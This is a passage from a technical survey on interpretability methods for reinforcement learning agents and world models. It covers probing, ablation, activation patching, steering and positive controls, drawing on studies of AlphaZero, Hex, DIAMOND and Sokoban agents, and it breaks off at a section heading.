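Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses what the probes read by pushing the transformer's internal state along a probe's direction and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. At the largest push reported, the change was about 16 times greater for the paddle than for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence is weak, because a larger push in almost any direction should change the predictions more,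 and Zhang does not compare the probe directions with random ones. Zhang also measures only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moves the way the edit implies.

Zhang also looked at attention, which determines how much a transformer draws on each token. Some of IRIS's 40 attention heads concentrated on particular parts of the screen. Zhang also replaced tokens one at a time to see which ones IRIS's predictions depended on. By far the most important was the token in the top corner, which contains the score and some bricks. Replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. A player has little use for the score when deciding where to move the paddle, so a token's importance for predicting the next image may be a poor guide to its importance for choosing an action.

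All of these tests concern the world model's predictions. Since DIAMOND's policy doesn't read the world model's latent state, whatever a probe finds there can affect the agent only through the images it trains on. High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that those images are correct. Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same 100,000 frames of expert play and found that the game score and the bricks in IRIS's imagined Breakout frames were inconsistent from one frame to the next. If the game score was as easy to decode in their version of IRIS as in Zhang's, the encoder had recorded it and a later step failed to preserve it.

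### Chess and Hex

The best-known probing study of a reinforcement learning agent is McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves with a tree search like MuZero's, but it uses the real rules of the game instead of learned dynamics. The researchers probed its network without the search, on positions from human games. They tested for concepts that included the parts of the chess program Stockfish's evaluation and 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

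Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the board, and became much easier to read as training went on. A linear probe on the later layers predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an R² above 0.75. Another predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, with accuracy that rose from layer to layer. The network therefore seems to look at least one move ahead before any search begins.

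The probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all of them. The probe had apparently picked up something related to Stockfish's evaluation but not identical to it. McGrath and colleagues also warn that changing one concept on its own may be impossible. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

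In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared what an AlphaZero agent encodes with what it can do. The agent played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, here 9 by 9, with a chain of pieces. Players learn patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. The researchers trained probes to detect nine such patterns. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, which preserved the information but destroyed the patterns. Patterns involving ladders along the edge of the board were easy to detect even after the scrambling, so the high accuracy of those probes was weak evidence that the agent had encoded the patterns.

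Use was tested on boards that the agent would win only if it played the move the pattern called for. By the end of training, it could do this for all the patterns that help connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. It wasted moves on them in a quarter of the tests, and the probes for them were also less selective. This may be because a wasted move makes no difference in a game that is already won.

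In Hex, the encoding and use of patterns were correlated, but both could have improved with training for separate reasons. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge they did not show that failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board causes the agent to misplay it. Later sections cover probes for plans in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and for velocity in control tasks.

### Decodable but unused

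In the simplest case, it is easy to see how a probe can succeed on information that the policy ignores. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with log-odds u · z. Pushing the latent state a distance α along the probe's direction ŵ, a vector of length 1, changes the log-odds by

α (u · ŵ)

The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on u. The earlier agent that follows wall colour has u = (0, 2), and the door probe has ŵ = (1, 0), so u · ŵ = 0 and the push has no effect.

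In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the properties that probes can read from its internal states. They removed properties such as part of speech from those states and measured how much BERT's word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much removing it hurt the predictions.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. It learned from worked solutions rather than reward, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent, but it does refine a latent state step by step. That state has two parts, and the network updates one less often than the other. A linear probe on the slower part predicted with 88% accuracy whether a digit clashed with another in its row. Removing the probes' directions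 affected the solutions about as little as removing random directions, but setting the whole slower part to zero at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19 percentage points.

Some of the probes in this experiment may have extracted very little information. The probe for whether a cell was correct scored 82.5%, but the network filled in about 82% of cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would score about the same. The same information may also be present in other directions, in which case removing one direction would not remove it. The experiment therefore shows only that these directions are not especially important to the network, not that the network ignores the rules of Sudoku.

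Replacing whole parts of the state gave a clearer contrast. In mazes, probes read the validity of the path about equally well from the faster and slower parts, but replacing each part had different effects. Swapping in the faster part from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points at every step tested. Swapping in the slower part had little effect until the last step, where the share fell by 26 points.

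*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of agent: large language models that read a text description of their situation and reply with an action. The models had not been trained on the two tasks, which were finding a way through a 5 by 5 grid and shopping on a simulated website. In the grid task, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the value of each move, measured by the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far.

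Across three models, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The probe also did well when the agent had to make a detour, so it was not just choosing whichever move pointed towards the goal. But the comparison favours the probe, because the probe had learned from correct answers on 1,200 maps and the model had not.

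Pushing the models' internal states along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on their choices. The researchers then learned a different edit from how the internal states change when the values of the moves change. This edit shifted the choices more reliably and raised the smallest model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%.

The two kinds of edit can differ because the best direction for reading a property may not be the direction the state moves when that property changes. Suppose a latent state contains the numbers d + n and n, where d is the door's side and n is unrelated noise. A probe can read d perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first. But moving the door changes only the first number, so an edit along the probe's direction, which changes both, produces a state that moving the door would not.

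These findings don't apply directly to agents whose policies and latent states were learned together from reward, because that training favors policies that use whatever helps. But in two of five such agents, Allchin's edits of the decoded state worked no better than random edits.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Suppose an encoder stores two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the door is on the right when they are equal and on the left otherwise. Neither number alone is correlated with the door's side, so a linear probe can do no better than predict the average, which gives an R² of 0. A policy with a hidden layer can still compare the two numbers and go to the door every time.

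Something similar seems to happen inside DIAMOND. In one of its later layers, Zhang's linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while the small neural network reached 0.91. In AlphaZero, several concepts were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had either used the information and discarded it or converted it into a nonlinear form. A probe of only the last layer would miss such a concept, even if the concept had contributed to the move.

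A probe can also fail because of how the experimenter restricts it. Each layer has 16,384 numbers, so McGrath and colleagues used a penalty that pushed most of the probe's weights to zero. In their example, a network marks a capturable queen at whichever square it stands on. Under this penalty, the probe might read only the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest. More flexible probes avoid this problem, but Hewitt and Liang's results show that they can also learn labels unrelated to how the network organises its information.

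An agent that searches may be able to play a pattern correctly even if its policy network does not encode that pattern. Lovering and colleagues found that the Hex agent began to pass their tests of play before their probes began to improve. The search seemed to find the winning moves first, by trying them out, and the network learned the patterns later as it learned to imitate the search.

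## How do researchers test whether a latent state causes an action?

To test whether an agent acts on the information a probe decodes from its latent state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the action changes as a result. They can change the environment so that the encoder produces a different latent state, or edit the latent state directly before it reaches the policy.

### Changing the environment

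The simplest procedure is to save a situation s in a game, alter one feature of it to get s′, and run the agent as usual on both. The effect on the action is

effect = average over s of D( π(· | z(s)), π(· | z(s′)) )

where D is again a distance between two sets of action probabilities. A positive result shows that the agent responds to the feature. A null result shows that it doesn't respond in the situations tested. Neither result locates the feature in the latent state. The advantage of this method is that s′ can be a situation the game itself could produce, so the encoder receives an ordinary image.

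Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this method to check explanations based on saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make it is to blur one small region at a time and measure how much the output changes. In 11 papers, the researchers found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence.

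For their own tests, they used ToyBox, a version of some Atari games in which the experimenter can set every variable. In Breakout, they tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The tunnel lights up in saliency maps, and if the claim explained this, the bright area should move with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, enemies close to the player looked more salient in the maps, but moving them closer had almost no effect on their saliency.

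These two tests measured saliency, not actions, so they undermine the explanations without showing that the agent ignores tunnels or enemies. A third test measured reward in Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.

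The displayed score therefore influenced this agent, although Lu and colleagues use it as their example of a non-causal factor. Amidar is deterministic, and Atrey and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the score to look up its next move on a memorised route. Whether a feature is causal can differ between agents and games, so researchers have to test it each time.

Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player to a new square also changes its distance to every enemy. Blurring part of the image has a different problem, which is that it produces a picture the game would never show.

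Researchers can also intervene on the actions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to every action a trained agent chooses and record the return. They then fit a simple causal model that summarises which patterns of states and actions raise or lower the return. This can explain why a policy succeeds or fails, for instance at robot table tennis, but not why the agent chose its original actions, because the intervention leaves the latent state unchanged.

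### Removing part of the latent state

Researchers ablate a component zᵢ by replacing its value with zero, its average over many situations, or its value in a randomly chosen situation (resampling).

The choice of replacement value can make the same component seem important or almost irrelevant. Take the door-following agent from the first section, whose log-odds of choosing right are 2d, and suppose that the door is on the right in 90% of rooms. In a room with the door on the right, P(right) is 0.88. Setting d to zero lowers it to 0.50, while setting d to its average of 0.8 lowers it only to 0.83. Resampling leaves d unchanged nine times out of ten and otherwise flips it, so P(right) averages 0.80.

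Also, d is never 0 or 0.8 in a real room, and a more complicated policy might respond unpredictably to such values. Resampling only uses values of d that occur, though it can still combine them with a z in which they would not occur.

A property may lie along a direction in the latent state instead of in one component. To remove the direction ŵ, a vector of length 1, the experimenter subtracts the part of z that lies along it:

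z′ = z − (ŵ · z) ŵ

Using ŵ · (z − z̄) in place of ŵ · z sets the component of z along ŵ to its average instead of zero. If other directions also encode the property, the experimenter can train a new probe on the edited states, remove its direction too, and repeat until probes of that type can no longer predict the property. Each round also removes unrelated information, so a fair comparison is to remove the same number of random directions.

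If ablating part of the latent state changes the action, the policy was sensitive to something in that part, but the experimenter still has to show which content mattered. If the action stays the same, the policy may not use that part, or it may be able to get the same information elsewhere.

### Two copies of the door's side

The first section described an agent that stores the door's side twice, as d₁ and d₂. A change to its policy shows how misleading a null result can be. Suppose the log-odds of going right are now

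2 · sign(d₁ + d₂)

where sign gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The table shows what happens in a room with the door on the right.

| Edit | d₁ + d₂ | P(right) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.88 |
| set d₁ to 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| set d₂ to 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| flip d₁ | 0 | 0.50 |
| flip both | −2 | 0.12 |

An experimenter who zeroed one component at a time would conclude that neither affects the action, although together they determine it completely. Flipping d₁ reveals its influence because the flipped value conflicts with d₂, whereas zeroing d₁ leaves d₂ to determine the action alone.

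Testing components in pairs would solve the problem here, but a latent state with 192 numbers has 18,336 pairs, and if there were three copies, removing two would still leave one. Some networks also have backup components that do nothing until another part fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes that such backups can hide a component's importance in language models. An ablation then shows how the damaged network works, which may differ from how the intact one does.

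### Patching in values from another situation

Activation patching replaces part of the latent state with its value from a comparison situation. Makelov and colleagues describe the steps for a language model that can complete sentences about where landmarks are. The experimenter first runs the model on an unfinished sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower and stores the output of one component. The experimenter then runs it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, replacing that component's output with the stored value. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for retrieving locations.

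To test an agent, a researcher would choose two rooms, A and B, that differ only in which side the door is on. If a component encodes the door's side and the policy uses that component, copying its value from the run in A into the run in B should make the agent act in B as it does in A. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the policy may not use the component, another copy of the information may outweigh it, or the component may have had the same value in both rooms.

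To patch only one direction v, again of length 1, the experimenter uses

z_B′ = z_B + (v · z_A − v · z_B) v

Directions matter because individual neurons often play several roles, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Suppose an encoder stores the door's side d (−1 for left, 1 for right) and the wall colour c (1 for green) as two mixtures, (d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2. Both rooms have green walls. The latent state is (0, −√2) in room A, where the door is on the left, and (√2, 0) in room B, where it is on the right. Copying only the first number from A into B gives (0, 0), which corresponds to no door side and no colour. Copying A's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 into B instead gives (0, −√2), which is room A's latent state.

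Distributed alignment search learns such a direction, or a subspace of several directions, from examples. For the door agent, one could use gradient descent to minimise

L = −average of ln π( a_A | z_B′ )

where a_A is the action that suits the door's side in A. Some of the training pairs have the door on the same side in both rooms, which discourages patches that change the action when they shouldn't. Wu and colleagues score the result by interchange intervention accuracy. This is the percentage of patches after which the network's output matches the prediction of a simple causal model, such as "go to the side the door is on". The experimenter should measure it on new pairs, since the search will use any direction that worked on the old ones.

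### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A learned direction can pass this test even though the network normally computes its output in another way. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so this pathway is dormant. The signal passes through h₃.

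Now let x be the door's side, and patch from a room with x = −1 into a room with x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The patch has exactly the intended effect without changing h₃. It works because h₁ differs between the rooms, and patching along v turns part of that difference into a change in h₂.

To detect this, the researchers split v into a part that the next layer ignores and a remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. If the patch no longer works, the original patch probably depended on a dormant pathway. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John went to a shop and John gave something to someone, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The patches were meant to make it name John by changing its record of which name came first. The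 table shows how much the patches reduced the log-odds in favour of the correct name, and how often the model gave the wrong one.

| Patched part | Fall in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| one whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| a learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| a learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
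| the same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. A fall above 100% means the model now favours the wrong name on average. In the single layer, patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching everything, which is a warning sign. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of that effect, but the direction in the residual stream passed the test.

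Wu and colleagues object to calling such results illusions. They argue that real inputs make the hidden numbers vary along directions that have no effect on the next layer, so a faithful direction will often include a part that has no effect either. Their example is the direction of h₃ in the copying network. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5, but they calculate that the output would be only 1.8 without that part.

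Their figure depends on leaving the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to (0, 2, 1)/√5 changes the hidden numbers to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Removing the ignored part of the dormant-pathway direction leaves the same vector, which also works perfectly. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the directions' roles.

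Wu and colleagues raise a more serious objection about the flipped answers. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, because their own searches in another language model reached about 85%. But the low figure doesn't make the patch any more faithful.

It is also useful to check whether an agent's edited latent state resembles any state the agent reaches on its own. In the copying network, every real input gives h₁ = h₃ and h₂ = 0, but the patched vector (0, −1, 1) breaks both rules. A successful patch like this shows that the policy could respond to a direction in the latent space, but not that it normally does.

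### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to the latent state:

z′ = z + αv

A common choice for v is the average latent state in rooms with the door on the right minus the average in rooms with the door on the left. Unlike patching, steering doesn't need a matching room at the time of the edit, and the experimenter can vary its strength α. A later section describes how researchers have steered agents in Sokoban and in mazes.

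The strength of an edit affects what a positive result means. In the agent with log-odds 2d, moving d from 1 to −1 lowers P(right) to 0.12, as moving the real door would. Moving d to −3 lowers P(right) to 0.002, which is lower than any real door position would produce. If an edit works only at that strength, the agent may never use the direction in ordinary play. A sensible first test therefore uses an edit as large as the natural difference between the two kinds of room. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the direction may be wrong, or the policy may rely on other information.

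### Finding a small part that is enough

Ablation tests whether the agent needs a component. A different approach is to look for the smallest set of components that is enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour. The experimenter gives each component a mask value mᵢ of 1 if it stays and 0 if a reference value z̃ᵢ replaces it, then minimises

average of D( π(· | z), π(· | m⊙z + (1 − m)⊙z̃) ) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

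Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element, and λ sets the penalty for each component kept. Masking the network's weights in the same way gives a small subnetwork. A later section covers such subnetworks in DreamerV3.

A positive result shows that the kept part is sufficient, but not that the discarded part is useless. In the example with two copies of the door's side, suppose the reference value is zero. The search can then keep either d₁ or d₂, although both affect the intact agent equally. If the search uses resampled values instead, the discarded copy conflicts with the kept one half the time, so the search has to keep both. If no small set is enough, the relevant information may be widely distributed, or the search may have failed.

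Lu and colleagues build masks into training. For each part of the reward, such as filling a hole or hitting a gopher, a mask selects latent factors that predict it. Further losses make each selection sparse and discourage overlap between selections. This approach may make an agent easier to understand, but it doesn't test an ordinary trained agent, because the masks help determine what the encoder and the value estimates learn.

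### Choosing what to measure

The same edit can look strong or weak depending on the outcome. The table compares four common measures.

| Measure | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| change in action probabilities or log-odds | detects partial effects | the chosen action may stay the same |
| share of actions flipped | shows actual changes of decision | ignores shifts that stop short of a flip |
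| change in return | shows whether the edit matters for the task | any damage can lower it |
| predicted change of whole behaviour | hard to produce by general damage | requires a specific prediction in advance |

The patch in GPT-2's single layer shows how the first two can give different results. It cut the average log-odds in favour of the correct name by 46.7%, from about 3.5 (odds of 33 to 1) to about 1.9 (6 to 1), so the model still usually gives the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer log-odds because several components often contribute to one decision, and three with this much influence could together change the answer. Conversely, an agent that always takes its most probable action will switch if an edit changes P(right) from 0.51 to 0.49, even though the probability has barely changed.

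Return is a less specific measure of an edit's effect than behaviour. An agent with a damaged latent state may earn a low return for many reasons, while one that switches to another route of equal length will earn the same return as before. The strongest evidence comes from an edit that produces a particular new behaviour, such as walking to the door's location as encoded in the edited latent state, and leaves the agent's other abilities intact.

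Long-term measures also include feedback through the environment. If an edit changes the action, the agent receives a different observation at the next step, and its encoder computes a different latent state. An edit that has a 5% chance of changing the action at each step, independently of other steps, will change at least one action in about 64% of 20-step episodes. By the end of an episode, the agent may be in a different room, and most of the difference in its latent state may come from its new observations.

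To separate these effects, the experimenter can run the edited agent on a recording of the original observations, so its actions can't affect what it sees next. This isolates the internal effect of the edit. Letting the agent act freely then gives the total effect. Repeated edits to recurrent agents are harder to interpret because traces of earlier edits remain in the agent's memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well in that case.

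### Positive controls and a robot's missing latent

A null result is more convincing if the same test has been shown to detect an effect when there is one. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, used such positive controls in a study of Action Chunking Transformers, which are robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. During training, an encoder compresses each demonstrated sequence of 100 actions into a latent vector of 32 numbers, which helps the policy reproduce the sequence. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstration to encode, so the program sets all 32 numbers to zero. The encoder can therefore affect the robot's behaviour only through training.

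The original paper on these policies reported that training without the encoder lowered the success rate from 35.3% to 2% on two simulated tasks. In Kang's first re-run, training without it raised the rate from 26.0% to 45.2%, but the images had gone through lossy video compression. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). The large drop in the original paper did not reappear, but the encoder could still help or harm somewhat.

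The comparison also depended on which saved version of the policy Kang evaluated. On one task, the encoder's policies were 4.4 points ahead at the end of training but 4.1 points behind when Kang used the versions with the lowest validation loss.

Kang got a clearer answer by editing the trained policies. In six runs, replacing the latent vector with zeros or with the vector from another sequence changed the error in reproducing demonstrations by no more than 1%. Positive controls showed that this measurement could detect a useful latent vector. In a task where the robot pushes an object across a surface, the latent vector reduced the error by 14.4%. On one of the original tasks, the latent vector reduced the error by 84% after Kang removed the KL penalty on the information it contains.

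It remains unclear why the latent was so little use. Lowering the weight of that penalty from its default of 10 to 0.001 made almost no difference, even though at the default weight, storing one nat of information adds 10 to the loss, while the entire reconstruction error is about 0.09.

### Random vectors and low-rank carriers

Any edit to a latent state can disturb the network, so researchers compare the edit's effect with that of random vectors of the same length. An edit can easily outperform this control when the latent state has many dimensions, because a random direction then barely overlaps with any given direction. In 192 dimensions, the overlap is typically about 1/√192, or 7%. An edit that outperforms random vectors uses a more influential direction than most, but that direction may not represent what the researchers think it does. A stricter control is an equally precise edit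 aimed at the wrong object or property.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses both controls in a world model of two colliding discs, a recurrent network with a latent state of 192 numbers. Liu and Chen wanted to change one disc's velocity with a single edit and then let the model predict the next 12 steps without new observations.

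They first fed the model 1,024 pairs of histories that were identical until the last observation, where one component of one disc's velocity differed. They recorded the difference between the two latent states in each pair and extracted the main directions of these differences. Next, they fitted a linear formula that takes the positions and velocities of the discs and the desired change, and gives the distance to move along each direction. The edit is

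z′ = z + Uc

where the columns of U are the directions and c contains the distances. The researchers call the space spanned by these directions a low-rank carrier.

Four was the smallest number of directions that worked among those the researchers tested; one and two failed. They then repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks, and the edit met all the criteria in two of them. Random vectors of equal length did not produce the intended future in any of the three, and edits aimed at the wrong disc also failed. The four directions were fitted only to changes in one velocity component, but they also worked when both components of a disc's velocity were changed at once.

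After one step, only about 2% to 3% of the edit's effect remained within the four directions, according to a linear approximation of the network, and the rest had spread through the latent state. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model stores velocity in four numbers. The directions are a convenient place to insert a change, which the whole network then carries forward.

Predictions made after editing a disc's position passed the basic accuracy test in all three networks, but so did predictions made after a random edit or no edit. Without these controls, the researchers might have concluded that the intervention had succeeded when the test was too easy. The study also has no agent and sets all actions to zero, so it concerns only how a latent state affects predictions.

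### Does an edit last?

An edit can correct one prediction but have little effect on later ones. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three world models: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which predicts latent states with a transformer. The paper tested each model on Crafter, CoinRun and Cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole.

The researchers let a model predict several steps, edited its internal state once, and let it predict eight more steps. They also ran an unedited copy with the same actions and random numbers, so any difference came from the edit. They used 229 starting events and three random seeds.

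One edit replaced the model's internal state with the state it computes from the real observation. This reference patch uses information that would not normally be available, and shows how much a good edit could achieve. In one CoinRun event, it raised STORM's accuracy in predicting the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited copy.

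They also tested ten fitted editors, which learn to predict a correction without access to the real observation's internal state. These included probe directions, steering vectors and an adaptation of Liu and Chen's method. The table shows average improvements over the unedited predictions, in percentage points. The accuracy measure differs between tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a task.

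| Model and task | Reference patch, at once | Reference patch, next 8 steps | Best fitted editor, next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
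| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch improved later predictions in all nine combinations and beat the best fitted editor in eight. In five combinations, its benefit shrank as the rollout got longer. The fitted editors were much weaker, and many of their gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The version of Liu and Chen's method gained at most 1.09 points, though it had only 15 to 36 training events per task instead of 1,024 pairs.

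Yao and colleagues found three reasons for the weakness. Some edits were too small. In DIAMOND on Crafter, even the reference patch helped little when they shrank it to the size of one fitted edit. Other edits pointed in the wrong direction, since a reference patch of equal size still helped. Editors also transferred poorly to new episodes and levels. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on test data than on validation data, and 25 changed from helpful to harmful.

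Training an editor to improve the next four predictions, instead of the current one, helped in some cases. The clearest case was DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the gain over eight steps rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. But the same change made DIAMOND's predictions worse on CoinRun.

The researchers also traced how an edit persists by restoring one part of the model to its unedited value at the next step. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest generated frame removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, restoring the sampled part z left most of the effect in place, but restoring the memory h removed it. In STORM, both the latest latent state and the stored history carried some of the effect.

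These scores compare predicted images with real ones, so they don't measure whether any action changed. The trained policies of DreamerV3 and DIAMOND act without using the world model's predictions, so these edits would not change their real actions unless training continued.

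## Do agents trained without a world model act on what their latent state holds?

Researchers have found plans, maps and goal locations in the latent states of model-free agents, which learn a policy without learning a separate model of what their actions lead to. In several cases, they changed an agent's behaviour in a predicted way by editing these representations. A model-free agent might instead have managed with fixed responses to what it observes, in which case its latent state would contain little about the future.

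### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect capable agents to learn how their environment works. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, one can reconstruct a predictive model of its environment just by giving it goals and watching what it does.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

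Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability P whenever the agent pushes it. We let the agent choose between two tasks. It can press a red button and then get the door to open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then get it to open more than k times. An ideal agent presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. If P is 0.7, the agent presses blue when k is 6, because the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65. It presses red when k is 7, because the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62. We can infer from this switch that P is about 0.7, even if we never watch the agent push the door.

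Longer goals give more precise estimates. If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a failure rate of 0.1, and at most 0.09 for a failure rate of 0.5. So if an agent's goals are long enough, its choices reveal a fairly accurate model even when it succeeds only half as often as it could. This doesn't hold for goals that depend only on the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

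They also tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the reconstructed model was still low.

The reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, so the result doesn't show that the model is in the agent's latent state. A lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, even though it would have no latent state and make no predictions. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for something like planning. The theorem also covers only agents that can pursue many goals on request, which an agent trained on a single game usually can't.

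*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to policies that choose randomly, provided the failure rate is below one half. The door example shows why the proof needs this limit. An agent that picks a button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half the best achievable chance, but its choices reveal nothing about the door.

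Cifuentes also covers environments that the agent observes only partly, and finds that even an agent that cannot tell any two states apart would have to know the transition probabilities. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to detect that it has. There is also no time limit, so after pressing the right button the agent can move at random. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness, and that it fails if the goals refer to observations instead.

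### Reading routes from a Sokoban agent

Researchers have to look inside a model-free agent to find out whether it uses anything like a model. The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had trained for 250 million steps and plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Its recurrent network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these numbers in three rounds, called ticks, before each action.

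The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. The probes did far better than probes that read the raw board. Giving them the eight neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the network seems to keep its information about a square at that square's own position.

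When the researchers drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. From one tick to the next, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one.

In 1,000 episodes, the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over these ticks. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the improvement must come from the network's processing. Extra time also helps the agent play. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that showing an agent of this design the first observation ten times raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

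Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. They counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved when given five extra steps to think. Copies with more readable routes gained more from the extra time. This fits the idea that the agent uses the routes, but the routes' readability and the benefit of extra time could also have increased with training for separate reasons, as in the Hex experiment described earlier.

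### Forcing the agent to take a longer route

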